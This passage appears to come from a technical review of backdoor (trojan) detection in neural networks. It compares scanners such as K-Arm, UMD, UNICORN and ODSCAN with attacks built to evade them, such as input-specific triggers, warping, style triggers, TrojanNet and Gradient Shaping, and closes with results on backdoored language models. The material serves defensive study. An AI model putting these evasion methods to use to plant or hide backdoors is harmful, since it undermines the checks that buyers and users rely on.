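The remaining pairs each get two rounds of search. After that, K-Arm works on one pair at a time. It picks a pair at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest value of

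$$A=\frac{m_{\text{first}}-m_{\text{now}}}{\text{time spent}}+\frac{\beta}{m_{\text{now}}},$$

where $m_{\text{first}}$ and $m_{\text{now}}$ are the sizes of the first working mask and the current one, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term favours masks that are shrinking quickly, and the second favours masks that are already small. The random choices give slow starters another chance. In samples of trojaned networks from TrojAI, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of cases after the first two rounds, but in about 90% by the end.

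To reduce false alarms, K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction. If two classes are naturally similar, a small change should turn either into the other. A planted trigger that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs usually doesn't make the reverse easier. K-Arm therefore divides the score for one direction by the score for the other and favours pairs with a large ratio.

On three TrojAI rounds that included source-specific trojans, K-Arm classified 89–91% of networks correctly and took three to six minutes per network, while Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours. Without the symmetry check, K-Arm's accuracy was only 75–80%. On ImageNet, K-Arm correctly classified all six networks with source-specific trojans and all seven clean ones, taking a little over an hour per network.

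Shen and colleagues also tried to evade the first step by adding a training penalty that kept the target's score low on clean pictures. At one penalty strength, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' accuracy also fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. A milder penalty reduced detection accuracy to 70% and the networks' accuracy to 71.4%. Shen and colleagues left attacks on the search itself to future work.

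K-Arm reaches its final verdict by comparing the smallest mask with a fixed threshold, not by an outlier test. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold using 40 networks they knew to be clean or trojaned. A buyer with a single model can't easily tell whether the published threshold suits that model.

### When every label is a target

Suppose a network with ten labels yields mask sizes of 17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23. The median is 20, and the median distance from it is 1.5. The largest distance is 3, which gives an anomaly index of 3/(1.4826 × 1.5), or about 1.35, below the threshold of 2. Every label is easy to reach, but the network passes because the test compares the labels only with one another. If all ten masks were five times as large, the largest index would still be 1.35.

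Masks as small as these can arise when an attacker plants a separate trigger for each label. Wang and colleagues found that the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of 43 traffic-sign labels, or more than 3 of 10 digit labels, were targets. The searches still recovered a small trigger for every target, so a person inspecting the masks could have found the trojans the test missed.

An all-to-all trojan with a single trigger also leaves no outlier, but its masks should be larger because the trigger moves only one class to any given label. A search over all classes therefore faces the same difficulty as with a source-specific trojan.

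This kind of trojan is harder to plant, because the network must recognise the original class as well as the trigger. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) poisoned only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and reported an ASR of 87.8% with one target and 43.8% with ten. It raised the ASR of multi-target trojans by up to 28% by choosing more carefully which classes go to which targets. An attacker who trains the model can also use far more poisoned pictures, so the difficulty gives a buyer little protection.

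Xiang and colleagues compared several scanners on all-to-one and all-to-all trojans. The table gives the share of trojaned networks that each scanner detected.

| Scanner | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, all-to-all | Traffic signs, all-to-one | Traffic signs, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 30% | 85% | 35% |
| ABS | 90% | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| MNTD | 45% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
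| K-Arm | 100% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| UMD | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse also flagged 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, so on that dataset it was more likely to flag a clean network than one with an all-to-all trojan. K-Arm did best among the older scanners, probably because it searches pairs of classes and doesn't need one label to stand out. Xiang and colleagues used labelled networks to set the thresholds for K-Arm, ABS and MNTD, which gave them an advantage over Neural Cleanse and UMD.

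UMD, Xiang and colleagues' scanner, relies on all the planted pairs sharing one trigger. It recovers a pattern for every pair, then tests each pattern on the other pairs. In an all-to-all trojan, the pattern that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs should also turn speed-limit signs into warning signs, for example. A pattern that only exploits a natural resemblance between two classes should not work on other pairs. UMD groups the pairs whose patterns work on one another and checks whether the group's typical pattern is unusually small compared with those outside it.

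UMD's threshold rises with the number of comparisons. For $N$ pairs outside the group and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it is

$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}\big(0.95^{1/N}\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For an all-to-all trojan this gives about 3.2 with ten classes and 4.0 with 43, where Neural Cleanse would use 2 in both cases. UMD still flagged 10% of clean networks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 20% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also has to run all $K(K-1)$ searches, since it has no equivalent of K-Arm's early screening.

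A trojan with a single source class and a single target is the hardest case for UMD, because UMD needs at least two class pairs to form a group. UMD still detected eight of ten such trojans on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues explain that the trigger also worked on some classes the attacker had not chosen, which gave UMD more pairs to group. Cover images suppress this side effect, so a TaCT trojan would probably be harder for UMD to detect.

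## Triggers that change with the input or are split into parts

Neural Cleanse can miss a source-specific trojan because the trigger works on too few classes. It can also miss a trigger that works on every picture if that trigger lies outside the set of changes it searches. Each candidate applies the same mask $m$ and pattern $d$ to every picture, and only a planted trigger of this form guarantees a mask for the target class that is no larger than the trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the method as a search for the smallest adversarial patch. This can find a pattern added to any picture, but not a trigger that is already part of the scene.

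Some triggers have the right form but still need a large mask. A pattern blended at 10% strength over a 32×32 picture needs a mask of size 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. An opaque 10×10 patch needs a mask of about the same size, although a person might barely see the blended pattern.

Other triggers, such as a slight warping of the picture, don't have this form. Inversion can still expose them if the network has learned a simpler pattern that sets off the same trojan. In several of the experiments below, whether the network had learned such a pattern mattered more than the trigger's appearance.

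### Patterns computed from each picture

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, used a second network $g$ to compute a different pattern for each picture. The trojan gives the target label $t$ when a picture carries its own pattern and the correct label when it carries another picture's:

$$f\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot g(x_i)\big)=t,\qquad f\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot g(x_j)\big)=y_i\quad(j\neq i).$$

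The second condition defeats Neural Cleanse. Even if the search found one of the planted patterns, that pattern would work on only one picture, and the scanner needs a pattern that works on more than 99% of them. The mask therefore has to grow until it covers enough of the other pictures to change their classification without the trojan.

The attack success rate was above 99% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The networks still correctly classified 95.3%, 88.2% and 96.8% of images, respectively, when the images carried a trigger made for a different image. Neural Cleanse classified all three networks as clean.

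Searching for a trigger one picture at a time would not solve the problem, because clean networks also have small adversarial changes that flip their predictions on individual pictures. Nguyen and Tran point out that input-dependent triggers are hard to tell apart from these changes.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) hid a short string as noise in each picture, using the kind of encoder network that conceals messages in images. The attack success rate was 99.5% on 200 classes of ImageNet and 100% on photographs of 100 people. Neural Cleanse gave these trojaned networks a lower anomaly index than networks with patch triggers, and the patterns it recovered were meaningless.

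The scanner may have struggled for different reasons on the two datasets. On ImageNet, noise computed for one picture worked on another only 23.3% of the time, so no single pattern would have worked everywhere. On the faces, it worked 98.1% of the time, so the trigger was nearly universal. There, the scanner probably struggled because the noise covered the whole picture, which requires a large mask.

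Li and colleagues also tried DF-TND, a scanner that applies a universal adversarial pattern and checks whether one label's score rises far more than the others. They tuned its settings to favour detection, but the target label's score did not rise the most on either dataset.

An attacker can reuse a trigger generator across models. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports that a generator built for ImageNet also worked for a face-recognition task, and that its triggers did not transfer between pictures and evaded Neural Cleanse.

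### Warping the picture

WaNet moves the contents of a picture slightly instead of painting over them. In the attack that Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, describe, each point $u$ of the triggered picture takes its colour from a nearby point of the original:

$$T(x)(u)=x\big(u+M(u)\big).$$

The displacement $M$ is small, smooth and the same for every picture, so it is a single trigger in the space of displacements. Its effect on the pixels depends on the picture: a patch of clear sky hardly changes, while the edge of a sign shifts, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

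The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces. Forty people who had learned how the attack works misjudged 28% of a mixed set of clean and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% of the photos still produced the target label.

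Neural Cleanse detected an early version of the attack that used warping alone. The network had learned pixel-level traces left by the warp, and the scanner found a small pattern of scattered points that set off the trojan. Nguyen and Tran then trained the network to classify pictures correctly under other, random warps. This works much like the cover images in a TaCT trojan, which teach a network to ignore the trigger on images outside the source classes.

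Neural Cleanse classified the resulting networks as clean on all four datasets. On digits and CIFAR-10, their anomaly index was lower than that of untrojaned networks. The early and final versions used the same kind of trigger, so the difference came from what the network had learned from it.

### Changes of style

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a visual style as the trigger. Its attack, DFST, passes a picture through the attacker's secret generator, which makes the picture look as if it were taken at sunset. The generator changes each picture differently.

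Here too, the network first learned a shortcut. In one example it responded to a purple tint, just one part of the sunset style. ABS, which searches for simple colour filters, detected five of nine trojaned networks at this stage. Cheng and colleagues then repeatedly search for simple features that set off the trojan and train the network to ignore them, a process they call detoxification. The remaining trojan depends on many neurons acting together, so stimulating one neuron no longer exposes it.

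After detoxification, ABS detected none of the nine networks, which classified CIFAR-10 pictures, traffic signs, faces and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their attack success rates after the initial training ranged from 85.2% to 99.9%. Neural Cleanse also missed all nine, with anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92.

The style itself causes some misclassifications. The original, untrojaned networks classified only 55–88% of the sunset pictures correctly, so a user might notice errors on such pictures even without a trojan.

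Universal Litmus Patterns missed all three DFST networks that Cheng and colleagues tested it on. This is weaker evidence because they had trained the patterns on 1,000 networks from TrojAI, none of which contained a DFST trojan. They said retraining on DFST networks was infeasible because each one takes so long to make.

The DFST paper's timings suggest that training a detector on examples of the attack would take a lot of computing time but be possible. Poisoning and detoxifying one network took between 1.25 and 4 hours, so 500 networks would take roughly one to three months on a single graphics card, not counting the style generators. The experiment shows that DFST evades a fixed detector, but not whether it would evade one trained on such examples.

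### Ordinary objects as triggers

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary features that the network already recognises, as in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020). In a CIFAR-10 example from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), the trojaned network labels a picture that mixes an airplane and an automobile as "bird".

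Lin and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks with two scanners, and neither scanner detected any of the trojans. This is probably because a successful search would have to produce recognisable parts of both an airplane and an automobile, which would require a large mask and involve the same neurons that respond to these objects in clean pictures.

Beatrix, a detector that compares the network's internal responses to clean and triggered pictures, exposed the CIFAR-10 trojan. "Bird" was the only label whose anomaly index exceeded the threshold. But because Beatrix needs triggered pictures, it can help only after an attack has supplied them.

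In *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack*, Harikumar, Do and colleagues (2021) used a complete picture of an unrelated object as the trigger, instead of adding a trigger to a host picture. For instance, a traffic-sign classifier might give the target label to any photograph of a cat. New pictures of the chosen kind of object produced the target label 81.5% of the time on traffic-sign classifiers and 90.8% on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

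Neural Cleanse did not identify the true target label in any of the ten such networks for each dataset. It flagged six of the traffic-sign networks and three of the CIFAR-10 networks because of other labels, so a buyer would have rejected those nine for a reason unrelated to the trojan.

It is debatable how much a scanner should be expected to find here. Even a clean classifier trained only on traffic signs has to give an image of a cat some label. A trojaned one gives almost all cat images the same label, which the attacker chose.

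### Triggers split into parts

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates into one shared model. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split a trigger into several small patterns and had each malicious participant plant only one. The attacker uses the whole trigger at test time.

DBA evaded two defences that work during training, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA combines the participants' updates with a kind of median so that outliers have little influence. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. Splitting the trigger makes the malicious updates less extreme and less alike. Both defences need the participants' separate updates, so a buyer with only the finished model cannot use them.

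A scanner may therefore still catch an attack that evades RFA and FoolsGold. The complete trigger is still a fixed pattern in fixed places. Neural Cleanse penalises the total size of the mask but doesn't require it to be in one piece, so its search covers a few small, separate patches. If one part works by itself, the scanner only needs to find that smaller pattern.

TABOR should have more difficulty with a split trigger, because it penalises scattered patterns. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* reports that scattered triggers of irregular shape and size defeat both TABOR and Neural Cleanse. That result can't be attributed to scattering alone, because at least one trojan that Neural Cleanse missed also had a single source class.

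### Searching several spaces at once

One response is to widen the search. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a trigger as a fixed mask and pattern in some transformed version of the picture:

$$T(x)=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot d\big).$$

The function $\phi$ converts the picture into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula describes the Neural Cleanse stamp. With other choices of $\phi$, it can describe a colour filter, a warp or a reduction in the number of colour levels.

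The attacker's $\phi$ is unknown, so UNICORN searches for it together with the mask and pattern. It trains one neural network to represent $\phi$ and another to represent $\phi^{-1}$. Passing a clean picture through both networks must return it almost unchanged, the mask must be small in the new space, and the triggered picture must still look like the original.

Such a flexible search brings a new problem, because it could find a transformation that fools the network without having anything to do with a trojan. Wang and colleagues therefore add a test based on the network's internal features. Let $h$ be the part of the network that computes the features and $g$ the part that turns them into a label. UNICORN looks for a small share of the features, 10% by default, marked by a mask $m'$, such that

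$$g\big(m'\odot h(T(x))+(1-m')\odot h(x')\big)=t,$$

where $x'$ is a different, clean picture. In other words, a tenth of the features from a triggered picture should be enough to produce the target label even when the rest come from another picture. Wang and colleagues argue that a successful trojan behaves this way because it has to override whatever else the picture contains.

The UNICORN paper reports tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with eight kinds of trigger: patches, blended patterns, sinusoidal stripes, three colour filters, WaNet and reduced colour levels. The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60%. This figure measures how well the recovered triggers work on trojaned networks, not how often UNICORN would raise a false alarm on a clean one.

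The eight kinds don't include DFST, composite objects or the input-dependent patterns of Nguyen and Tran. Input-dependent patterns are particularly hard for UNICORN because even after it finds the right space, it assumes that one mask and one pattern work for every picture.

BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, first identifies the features that the network needs to classify clean pictures correctly. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that these features stay the same while the remaining ones change as much as possible. Because the generator computes a separate change for each picture, BTI-DBF can in principle represent triggers that vary with the input, which UNICORN's fixed pattern can't.

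Independent tests of these methods are scarce. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 defences and found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches. In its trials, the detectors Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN generally caught patch trojans but missed successful Narcissus trojans, which an attacker plants without changing any training labels. UNICORN could not run on greyscale digits without modification. All three detectors tended to do slightly better on ResNet18, a common type of network, than on others.

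### Isolate Trigger

Inversion can also fail because the search finds features of the target class instead of the trigger. On a face classifier, for example, the easiest way to make the network output "Hugh Jackman" may be to draw parts of his face. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that newer trojans exploit this by placing the trigger on top of the features that identify the source class.

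For each clean picture, their scanner looks for a change that moves the network away from the correct label, without specifying a new one, and records which label the network gives instead. Few pictures in a clean class should switch labels quickly, but if a trojan is present, pictures should switch sooner and tend to switch to the trojan's target label. The scanner doesn't need a separate search for every label, so this step took 0.53 seconds per picture on a classifier of 83 faces, compared with about 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

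A second, slower step recovers the trigger for the suspicious pairs of labels. It needs a clean reference network $f_s$, which the defender trains on the available clean data. For each slightly altered copy $x_i$ of a picture $x$, the scanner computes

$$E_i=\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert_2-\lVert f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

This measures how much more the scanned network $f$ reacts to a change at that location than the reference network does. The scanner keeps locations with intermediate values and suppresses the rest. Sun and colleagues reason that the strongest reactions come from features of the source class, the weakest from noise, and those in between from the trigger.

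The table shows the share of trojaned classes that Neural Cleanse and Isolate Trigger identified. The last column gives the average pixel difference between the original trigger and the one that Isolate Trigger recovered, where 0 means identical.

| Task and trigger | Neural Cleanse | Isolate Trigger | Pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99% | 99% | 0.005 |
| Digits, several patches | 89% | 99% | 0.003 |
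| Digits, stripes over the whole picture | 11% | 99% | 0.229 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 70% | 98% | 0.022 |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole picture | 10% | 83% | 0.290 |
| Faces, coloured square over the face | 95% | 99% | 0.071 |
| Faces, smile | 72% | 99% | none (no fixed pattern) |

The largest gains are on stripes that cover the whole picture, where Neural Cleanse fails because of the trigger's size. The evidence for the main argument is weaker. Neural Cleanse already identified 95% of the trojaned classes when the trigger was a coloured square over the face, so overlap with the source features had done little to hide it. The smile is a better example, since it is an ordinary facial feature with no fixed pattern to recover.

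Sun and colleagues did not test warping, DFST or patterns computed from each picture. Their method also needs a reference network, which a buyer with only a handful of clean pictures may not be able to train well enough for the comparison.

Isolate Trigger also finds triggers in clean networks. On untrojaned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, the patterns it recovered sent 81.4%, 73.7% and 90.5% of pictures to a single label. Sun and colleagues treat these patterns as natural trojans that a defender should repair, and retraining the networks on pictures carrying them reduced all three rates to below 0.3%. But a buyer who suspects the supplier would have trouble telling these patterns from a planted trigger. The reported accuracy is measured across classes within trojaned networks, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for clean ones.

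## Triggers that need an exact match or fire only sometimes

UNICORN and similar scanners search for triggers outside the range of changes that Neural Cleanse considers. A wider search doesn't help when the trigger is already within that range but gradient descent can't find it. This can happen even with a small patch, if the trojan responds only to a nearly exact copy of it. A trojan can also evade detection by responding to its trigger only some of the time.

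### Specificity and size

Trigger specificity is how closely an input must match the true trigger before the trojan activates, and it is separate from trigger size. Two trojans may both use a 4×4 square in the corner of an image, but one activates on almost any bright blob there and the other only on one arrangement of the 16 pixels. With the second trojan, a half-correct square has no more effect than a random one, so Neural Cleanse has no gradient to follow and returns a larger mask even though a small one exists.

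Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, measure this with the trigger effective radius. For $n$ triggered pictures $T(x_i)$, it is

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big\{\lVert\epsilon\rVert : f(T(x_i)+\epsilon)\neq f(T(x_i))\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ may change only the pixels under the trigger. The radius is the average amount of damage to the trigger that is just enough to change the network's answer. A small radius means high specificity.

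Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary trojans often tolerate more noise on the trigger than the network tolerates on the features it uses for its normal task. This helps explain how Neural Cleanse could recover patterns smaller than the planted ones. Across ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, differences in this tolerance, measured as a radius, accounted for about 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUROC. Other differences between the attacks may explain some of that, since the ten included WaNet and composite triggers, which are hard to invert for other reasons.

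When the radius is small, fewer starting points lead a search towards the trigger, and a search that gets close may step over it. For a trigger of 16 grey pixels, halving the error the trojan tolerates at each pixel shrinks the set of working patterns by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

### Gradient Shaping

Zhu and colleagues' attack, Gradient Shaping, makes a network respond more specifically to the exact trigger by adding training pictures that carry a slightly wrong version of it and keep their correct labels. These pictures teach the network to ignore an inexact trigger on any class, whereas the cover images in TaCT teach it to ignore the exact trigger on the wrong class. The method works with many kinds of trigger, and the attacker only has to contribute training data.

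The table gives each scanner's AUROC on CIFAR-10, with and without Gradient Shaping, for a patch trigger and for a composite trigger made of ordinary objects.

| Scanner | Patch | Patch, with shaping | Composite | Composite, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% | 70.1% | 61.0% |
| PixelBackdoor | 91.8% | 80.2% | 85.2% | 72.9% |

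Detection by Neural Cleanse and TABOR fell almost to chance. PixelBackdoor did much better, scoring a network trojaned with a shaped patch above a clean one four times in five. Given that result, Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that their attack defeats gradient-based inversion in general.

Neural Cleanse still performed poorly with smaller optimisation steps. Zhu and colleagues ran it with three optimisation algorithms and with steps well below the usual size, and at the smallest step size its AUROC on the shaped patch was still about 55%.

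The patterns recovered from networks trojaned with Gradient Shaping also had little to do with the trojan. When Zhu and colleagues retrained an ordinary patch-trojaned network to ignore the pattern that TABOR had found, the real trigger's ASR changed by 97.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points under Gradient Shaping. Many of the patterns recovered from shaped networks also worked on clean networks, so they were probably natural weaknesses.

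In digital tests of brightness and JPEG compression, the exact-match trojan's ASR stayed within seven points of the ordinary trojan's, and under reduced contrast it was higher. These tests matter because lighting and compression alter pictures in practice, which could stop a trigger that needs an exact match from firing.

If an attacker makes the trigger more fragile than the features of the normal task, a defence that trains with added noise can cancel it. Gradient Shaping did not make trojans easier to find by other means. For example, the AUROC of ABS on DFST networks fell from 67.4% to 63.1%, although a difference of that size means little with ten clean and ten trojaned networks.

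### TrojanNet

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, built specificity into the structure of the model. Their attack, TrojanNet, leaves the original network's weights alone and joins a second network of 32 neurons to it. The second network reads one 4×4 patch of the picture and outputs zeros unless it recognises a trigger there. In simplified form, the combined output is

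$$y(x)=h(x)\,g(x)+\big(1-h(x)\big)f(x),$$

where $f$ is the original network, $g$ gives the attacker's label, and $h$ is a switch that goes from 0 to 1 when the trigger is present. The gradient of the trojan's part is

$$\frac{\partial (hg)}{\partial x}=h\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}+g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}.$$

On a clean picture $h$ is 0, so the first term is also 0. The second term is small if $h$ is nearly constant around clean pictures. Tang and colleagues trained the small network not to respond to random image patches or patterns that almost match the trigger, so a scanner has almost no gradient to follow towards the trigger.

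The attack success rate was 100% on traffic signs, two face datasets and ImageNet, with a separate trigger for every label. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged an ordinary patch trojan but not this model, whose anomaly index was close to a clean network's and below the threshold of 2. NeuronInspect, which examines how each label's score responds to changes in clean pictures, also flagged the patch trojan but not this model.

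The index may also be low because Tang and colleagues planted a trigger for all 43 labels in their main experiments, which alone can make an outlier test fail. But they report that the pattern recovered for a target label was as large as the one for an untargeted label, as one would expect if the search never found the trigger.

TrojanNet's obvious weakness is the extra branch in its model file. A buyer who knows the expected architecture can check the file against it. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, report that such inspection can catch simple branches but often misses malicious parts that an attacker spreads over several branches or inserts when converting the model for deployment. They cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part. Tang and colleagues suggest searching instead for the smallest pattern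 that strongly activates each neuron. In a preliminary test on one TrojanNet neuron, the pattern showed where the trigger belonged.

### Task distance

Gradient Shaping and TrojanNet both make a trojaned network behave like a clean one on more inputs. The 2022 paper *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* treats trojan detection as distinguishing the task a model should perform from the one it actually performs. Detection becomes harder as the two tasks get closer. The final report of TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, includes an analysis of what determines the distance between them.

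A task here is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. Let $P$ be the clean task and $Q$ the trojaned one. Let $B$, the trojan region, be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $T(B)$ the same inputs with the trigger applied. The distance $d(P,Q)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks assign to any event. Four quantities control it:

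- $P(B)$ is the probability that an ordinary input falls in the trojan region.
- $\beta$ is the weight of triggered inputs in the trojaned task, relative to $P(B)$. It is high if training exaggerates how often triggers occur.
- $\kappa=P(B)/P(T(B))$ compares how often these inputs occur in normal use without the trigger and with it. A rare trigger makes it large.
- $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks differ among triggered inputs alone. It is 1 if they never give the same input the same label.

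With $Z=1-P(T(B))+\beta P(B)$, which makes the probabilities in $Q$ add up to 1, Reese and colleagues give the bound

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)P(B)\;\le\; d(P,Q)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\,P(B)$$

for $\kappa\beta\ge 1$, meaning that triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in the clean one.

The bound is most useful when $\Delta=1$, because the two sides are then equal and the distance is exactly $\beta P(B)/Z$. For smaller $\Delta$, the left-hand side can exceed the distance. Suppose $Q$ gives two triggered inputs probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, $P$ gives them 0.16 and 0.24, and the labels agree. The distance is 0.14, but the left-hand side is 0.18.

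Consider a trigger that never occurs naturally, with $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If it works on 90% of inputs, the distance is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083. If it works on 10%, the distance is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.010. Someone who saw one labelled input, equally likely to come from either task, could name the right task at most 54.1% of the time in the first case and 50.5% in the second.

Real trojans often fire on slightly altered triggers too, which in Reese and colleagues' account enlarges the trojan region and raises $P(B)$. Training also changes the network's answers on some inputs with no trigger, and these side effects raise $\beta$. A more specific trojan, with fewer activating inputs and fewer side effects, is therefore closer to the clean task.

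The analysis concerns a model's behavior, but a scanner may have other evidence, such as the model's structure. Even if TrojanNet's task were extremely close to the clean one, its extra branch would still be in the model file.

### Alternative triggers in ordinary trojans

Most trojans are far from this ideal. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that planting one trigger inevitably creates others, which look different but set off the same trojan. Their argument concerns the network's internal features. Let $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ be the average features of pictures with and without the trigger. The direction

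$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

shows how the trigger shifts them. Many different changes to a picture can produce a similar shift.

Moving the features of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures along $v$ raised the target's average probability from about 7% to nearly 100%. Abad and colleagues then searched for small changes to each picture that raised the target's probability and moved the features along $v$. The search succeeded for more than 99% of pictures on patch-trojaned CIFAR-10 networks.

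Removing the original trigger left many alternative triggers working. After repair with a method called BAN, the original triggers worked on only 8–21% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but alternative triggers worked on 74–87%. After repair with another method, NAD, the figures were 7–10% and 63–85%.

Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people assumed, because a defender doesn't need the exact trigger. This is reasonable for ordinary trojans but applies poorly to the trojans above, because it assumes that the planted trigger still works when slightly altered, and Gradient Shaping reduces that tolerance. The alternative triggers are also specific to each picture, and clean networks have picture-specific adversarial changes too. Alignment with $v$ helps distinguish the alternative triggers from these changes, but computing $v$ requires the original trigger, which a buyer doesn't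 have.

When Abad and colleagues searched for any change that made a trojaned network misclassify an input, without specifying the wrong label, the trojan's target was among the labels that came up least often. Isolate Trigger uses a shortcut that relies on the opposite tendency. The two searches differ in detail, so this result doesn't refute Isolate Trigger, but it is a reason to test the method on more kinds of trojan.

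### ODSCAN and object detectors

Triggers that need an exact match were a practical problem in TrojAI's rounds on object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the objects in a scene and label each one. Attackers can train such a network to respond only to a particular patch, and a scanner that recovers the wrong shape misses the trojan. Scanners must also consider many boxes, and existing ones such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes.

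ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of source and target classes that look most suspicious. For each pair, it searches for a patch near the source object that changes the label of the boxes around it. It starts with all the boxes, then focuses on those where the target class's score is rising most. It also restricts the patch to an adjustable polygon, which rules out diffuse patterns and makes an exact match more likely.

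Because the triggers are so specific, the patches ODSCAN recovers often succeed only 50–70% of the time, and adversarial patches on clean detectors can also succeed more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in the affected boxes to tell recovered triggers from adversarial patches. On 304 clean and 290 trojaned models, Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification. A scan took a few hundred seconds.

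Those results depend on local patches that turn one class into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on scene-wide triggers, which relabel every object, hide every object or fill the image with false detections. ODSCAN classified all 216 trojaned models as clean. Many of these attacks have no particular source or target class for ODSCAN to find, and some used patterned triggers, whereas its search assumed a single colour.

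Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the raw predictions, before the detector discards overlapping boxes. Let $b$ be these class shares and $r$ the class shares in the training data. With $m=(b+r)/2$, the suspicion score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D=\frac12\sum_c b_c\log\frac{b_c}{m_c}+\frac12\sum_c r_c\log\frac{r_c}{m_c}.$$

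In the task-distance analysis's terms, DistScan detects side effects. For example, a trojan that mislabels objects as "person" may make the detector propose "person" slightly too often even without the trigger.

DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%, but for every scanner, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test models. On further attacks and architectures, its mean AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. A buyer would also need the class frequencies of the training data. An attacker who knew about DistScan could try to keep those shares normal, which these experiments don't test.

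### Low-ASR trojans

A low-ASR trojan has a trigger that works on only a limited share of the inputs it is meant for. If it works on 20% of pictures, Neural Cleanse has to move most pictures to the target without the trojan's help, as with a source-specific trojan. The task distance also shrinks, because fewer inputs are in the trojan region.

An attacker may accept the lower rate if the model has many users or will receive the trigger many times. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

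Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's detectors on models that the evaluators had trained but left out of the official rounds because their trojans were too weak. On question answering, triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer with a score mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the official round required more than 0.75. The detectors performed nearly as well on these weaker trojans, with a median AUROC loss of less than 0.05 across all submissions.

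The results were much less consistent on large language models. Four teams' detectors had scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official models, but their scores on low-ASR models varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. The exact scores are unreliable because the test had only 12 low-ASR models. It also used a generous definition of "low", counting any ASR below 95%.

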